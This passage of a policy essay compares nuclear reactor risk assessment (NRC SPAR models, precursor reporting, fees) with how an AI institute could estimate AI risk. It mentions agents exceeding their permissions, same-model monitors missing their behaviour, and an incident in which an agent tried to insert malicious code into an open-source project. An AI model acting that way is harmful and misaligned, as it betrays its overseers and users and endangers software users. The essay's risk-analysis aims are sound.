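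A power cut, for example, is dangerous because a nuclear reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water even after it has shut down. Eide, Wierman and Rasmuson (2005) studied this danger with SPAR models of 103 plants. The numbers that follow are invented.

The analysts first build a fault tree for emergency power. The plant has two diesel generators, and either can keep the core cool. Each has a 5 per cent chance of failing when needed, so the chance that both fail independently is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, could also stop both at once, and the analysts estimate the chance of that at 0.15 per cent. The chance of losing emergency power is therefore about 0.4 per cent.

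The second step is the event tree. The plant loses outside power once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. If the generators then fail, there is a 10 per cent chance that staff can't restore power before the core overheats.

Core damage frequency from power cuts = 0.04 × 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.000016 a year

That is about once in 62,500 years of operation. An analyst who forgot the contaminated fuel would get once in 100,000 years instead. If the generators could only fail independently, having two would make a loss of emergency power 20 times less likely than having one. Because contaminated fuel can stop both, the loss is only about 12 times less likely. The analysts repeat the calculation for burst pipes and other starting events, then add the results.

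Core damage can occur without a catastrophe. At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity. Separate calculations cover how often radioactivity would escape and how much harm it would do. The NRC's SPAR models give a core damage frequency for every plant, but in 2024 the agency was still working on a full study that included the harm to the public.

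### Reports from operators

The NRC requires operators to report significant events. Operators also send records of equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. Coyne explains that the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory process these records, remove confidential details and publish industry-wide averages. SPAR models use these averages, so even the NRC depends on the industry for some of its evidence.

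NRC staff also search the event reports for "precursors", or near misses that could have led to core damage. For each one, they take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would have gone wrong too. In the invented plant, a power cut would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of damaging the core if both generators were available, and about a 1 in 200 chance if one was out for repair. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the chance was at least 1 in a million, and reports it to Congress if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. It publishes the results every year.

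The NRC can count precursors even in years without an accident. From a rise in that count, it can learn that plants are becoming less safe long before it could tell from the number of damaged cores.

### Fees, staff and cost

The NRC's budget for fiscal 2026 was $971.5 million, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The agency had to recover about $818.8 million (84 per cent) of this from the companies it regulates. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the annual fee at $5.55 million per power reactor.

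The risk models account for very little of that budget. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) gives staff estimates of the cost of maintaining them, $3 million for 2017 and $5.4 million for 2019. Either amount would fit within the US AI centre's $10 million. But the centre would first have to build its own models, and the NRC began developing its present ones in 1993. The centre also has none of the inspectors, failure records or trained risk analysts that the NRC already pays for.

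Fees could pay for similar work on AI. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each paid what the owner of one reactor pays, the fees would raise about $33 million a year, more than three times what Congress gives the centre. The fee would have to be compulsory, because a company that disliked a finding could stop paying a voluntary one.

But fee income has not protected the NRC from politics. Congress still sets its budget, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, with fixed deadlines for decisions and caps on some fees. The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer staff working directly on its main tasks in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, mostly because people had accepted a government offer to resign or left voluntarily for other reasons.

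### How far the two sets of results differ

In 2005 the NRC compared its models with the operators' and found that about 80 per cent of its core damage frequencies were within a factor of 2 of theirs. Most of the differences arose because the NRC used industry averages where operators used records from their own plants. A few assumptions sometimes explained the large gaps. Some people in the industry consider the NRC's models too pessimistic, while NRC staff attribute the differences mainly to the assumptions and inputs each side chooses.

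That is close agreement by the standards of AI risk. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human and AI estimates of the increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some places. But two reactor models can both be wrong even when they agree, because they use similar methods and draw on the same industry's experience.

The comparison is more useful for finding mistakes. Engineers who reviewed two of the SPAR models in 2009 called them an appropriate way to check an operator's analysis and "prompt questions" about it. They added that Idaho National Laboratory, which builds the models, had limited resources and limited access to data. An AI institute could use a simple model in the same way. If a developer estimated the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1 per cent and the institute estimated it at 2 per cent, officials would know which assumptions to ask about.

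In 2016 the NRC considered giving up its SPAR models to save money. One option was to rely on the operators' results, but a committee of senior managers told staff to stop studying it because it could compromise the agency's independence. Another was to run the operators' models in-house. Staff estimated that this would cost $6.5 million to $16.9 million in the first year, more than keeping the SPAR models, and the managers dropped that idea too.

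Since 1999, the NRC's policy has been to consider risk estimates together with other evidence, such as engineering judgement, rather than base decisions on the estimates alone. This is a sensible way to address the worry about false precision, and an AI institute could adopt the same policy from the start.

### The American assessment of global catastrophes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, which they could carry out without any AI company's permission.

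An assessment by the research organisation RAND (2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND finds that the overall risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the coming decade. For AI, it considers whether the technology could contribute to a nuclear war, a pandemic, environmental damage or the breakdown of government and essential services, and whether people could lose control over their collective future.

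RAND discusses the uncertainty and timing of the risk from AI but does not appear to have estimated its likelihood. Natural hazards are easier to quantify because geologists can date old eruptions and astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's path, whereas there is no record of past AI catastrophes.

Assessors could also count the same risk twice. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic over 30 years is 10 per cent without AI and 13 per cent with it. An assessor could put the extra 3 percentage points under pandemics or under AI, but putting them under both would exaggerate the total. An institute could avoid this by estimating how much AI adds to each existing danger, as SaferAI does for cyberattacks, and giving a separate figure only for loss of control.

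The assessment has also become outdated quickly, because AI models have become far better at hacking since 2024. A 30-year estimate of the risk from supervolcanoes would hardly have changed in that time.

### The British register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious dangers to the country. It covers 95 risks, from floods to attacks on a NATO ally, and scores most of them for likelihood and impact.

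For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they score the scenario's impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on factors including deaths, economic cost and lost services, and place its likelihood in one of five bands.

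| Score | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

These percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for deliberate attacks, because attackers' plans change faster. As a result, a flood in band 4 has a yearly chance of about 1 to 6 per cent, while an attack in the same band has a yearly chance of about 3 to 13 per cent.

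A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is in band 4 for likelihood and scores 5 for impact, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. Band 4 covers a wide range, but the entry is still a complete risk estimate, and a hospital manager can see from it that planning for a pandemic matters more than planning for something in band 1.

The government does not score AI separately. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, and covers it in a different document. AI still affects the scores of other risks, because officials must show how chronic risks could make sudden emergencies worse. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. If officials raised their estimate of how likely a cyberattack is, a reader of the register's grid could not tell how much of the increase was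 due to AI.

### AI as a chronic risk

The UK government's separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers 26 risks, including climate change and antibiotic resistance. It explains that the usual probability-based methods work less well for problems that are spread across society and last for years. It uses workshops and scenarios instead, and states that it is not trying to predict the future.

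The four pages on AI focus on the most advanced models. They describe misuse, biased decisions, lost jobs and an international arms race, and note that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. They give no likelihood for any of these and do not mention loss of control. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science wrote the analysis after consulting other departments and outside experts. It mentions AISI only as an example of the government's response to the risk and does not credit the institute's staff with contributing.

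In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, that the register already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the technology department, since abolished, had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. The government does not appear to have published the department's register, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains probabilities.

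Classing AI as a chronic risk makes sense for its effects on jobs or public trust, which may build up over decades. But an AI agent shutting down hospitals would fit the guide's definition of an acute risk, a discrete event that needs a sudden emergency response, and the next register could score it as one. In October the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and warned that a major one could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

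The lack of precedents is not a convincing reason to leave it out. The register already gives likelihoods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although the worst of these have few or no past cases. Officials rely on intelligence and expert judgement, and accept a wide range of uncertainty.

However, placing a risk in even a wide band requires some evidence. In the earlier invented example of an attack on hospitals, the yearly probability ranged from 0.01 to 33 per cent, which spans all five bands. AISI would have to narrow that range a great deal before a score would be very informative.

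### What carries over from reactors

A reactor's designers know what every pump and valve is for, so they can build a fault tree from their drawings. Nobody can yet build one for the inside of a frontier model, because its abilities are spread across billions of numbers that developers set by training, and it has no parts with known failure rates. An institute can still draw an event tree for what happens around the model. The tree could branch on whether an agent tries to exceed its permissions, whether a monitor notices, and whether staff stop the agent in time. SaferAI's six-step method similarly divides cyberattacks into stages.

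Reactors also change slowly. The NRC was increasing the number of SPAR models it updates each year from 6 to 12, and even at the higher rate, updating all 67 would take more than five years. OpenAI, by contrast, replaced GPT-6 Astra with a stronger version within months. An AI institute would need a risk model it could update in days, and much of its data on an old AI system might not apply to the new version.

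The lesson about diesel generators with contaminated fuel applies even more strongly to AI. A company may run thousands of copies of the same model, all with the same flaws. If it also uses a similar model to monitor them, the monitor may miss the behaviour it is supposed to catch. An analyst who assumed that these safeguards failed independently would underestimate the danger, perhaps by a very large factor.

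Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because criminals look for weak points and change their methods when one stops working. Coyne's account of the SPAR models covers equipment failures, fires, winds and earthquakes, which don't involve an adversary. For misuse, the register's practice of using intelligence and a short assessment period is a better guide than a reactor model.

The largest practical difference is that reactor operators must report significant events to the NRC, whereas the British government learns about most AI incidents through voluntary disclosure. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about that summer's incidents using reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. In October, Britain was still considering rules on near misses, and the EU's AI Office has only just begun to use its power to demand records.

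### Starting without accidents

Despite these differences, the history of reactor safety gives some reason to think that a numerical estimate of AI risk does not have to wait for better evidence. WASH-1400, the first major American study of reactor accidents, appeared in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. It estimated the frequency of accidents from the failures of individual parts, because commercial plants had had almost no serious accidents to count.

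In 1978, experts who reviewed the NRC's study were not sure its estimate covered every important way an accident could develop. They recommended that the NRC analyse real events as they occurred. The NRC accepted the criticism and started the precursor programme the following year to collect the missing evidence.

AI analysts lack the kind of failure records that engineers in the 1970s had for pumps and generators. AI institutes could begin collecting them now by measuring how often monitors miss forbidden actions, filters fail, and agents given ordinary work exceed their permissions.

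They could also copy the precursor programme. In AISI's July incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and the maintainer refused. Analysts would take the attempt as given and estimate the probability of each later step. Suppose a maintainer would accept the code 10 per cent of the time, it would then reach many users unnoticed 20 per cent of the time, and this would cause serious damage 5 per cent of the time. The chance of serious damage from that attempt would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, the level at which the NRC reports a reactor event to Congress.

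If developers reported 50 similar attempts in a year, the expected number of seriously damaging attacks would be 0.05, or one every 20 years. Experts would argue about each of the three percentages, and later incidents would show which were wrong. The estimate would leave out any kind of disaster that had not yet produced a near miss, as the reviewers of WASH-1400 feared for reactors. It would also be far too low if developers reported only the attempts that outsiders had already noticed.
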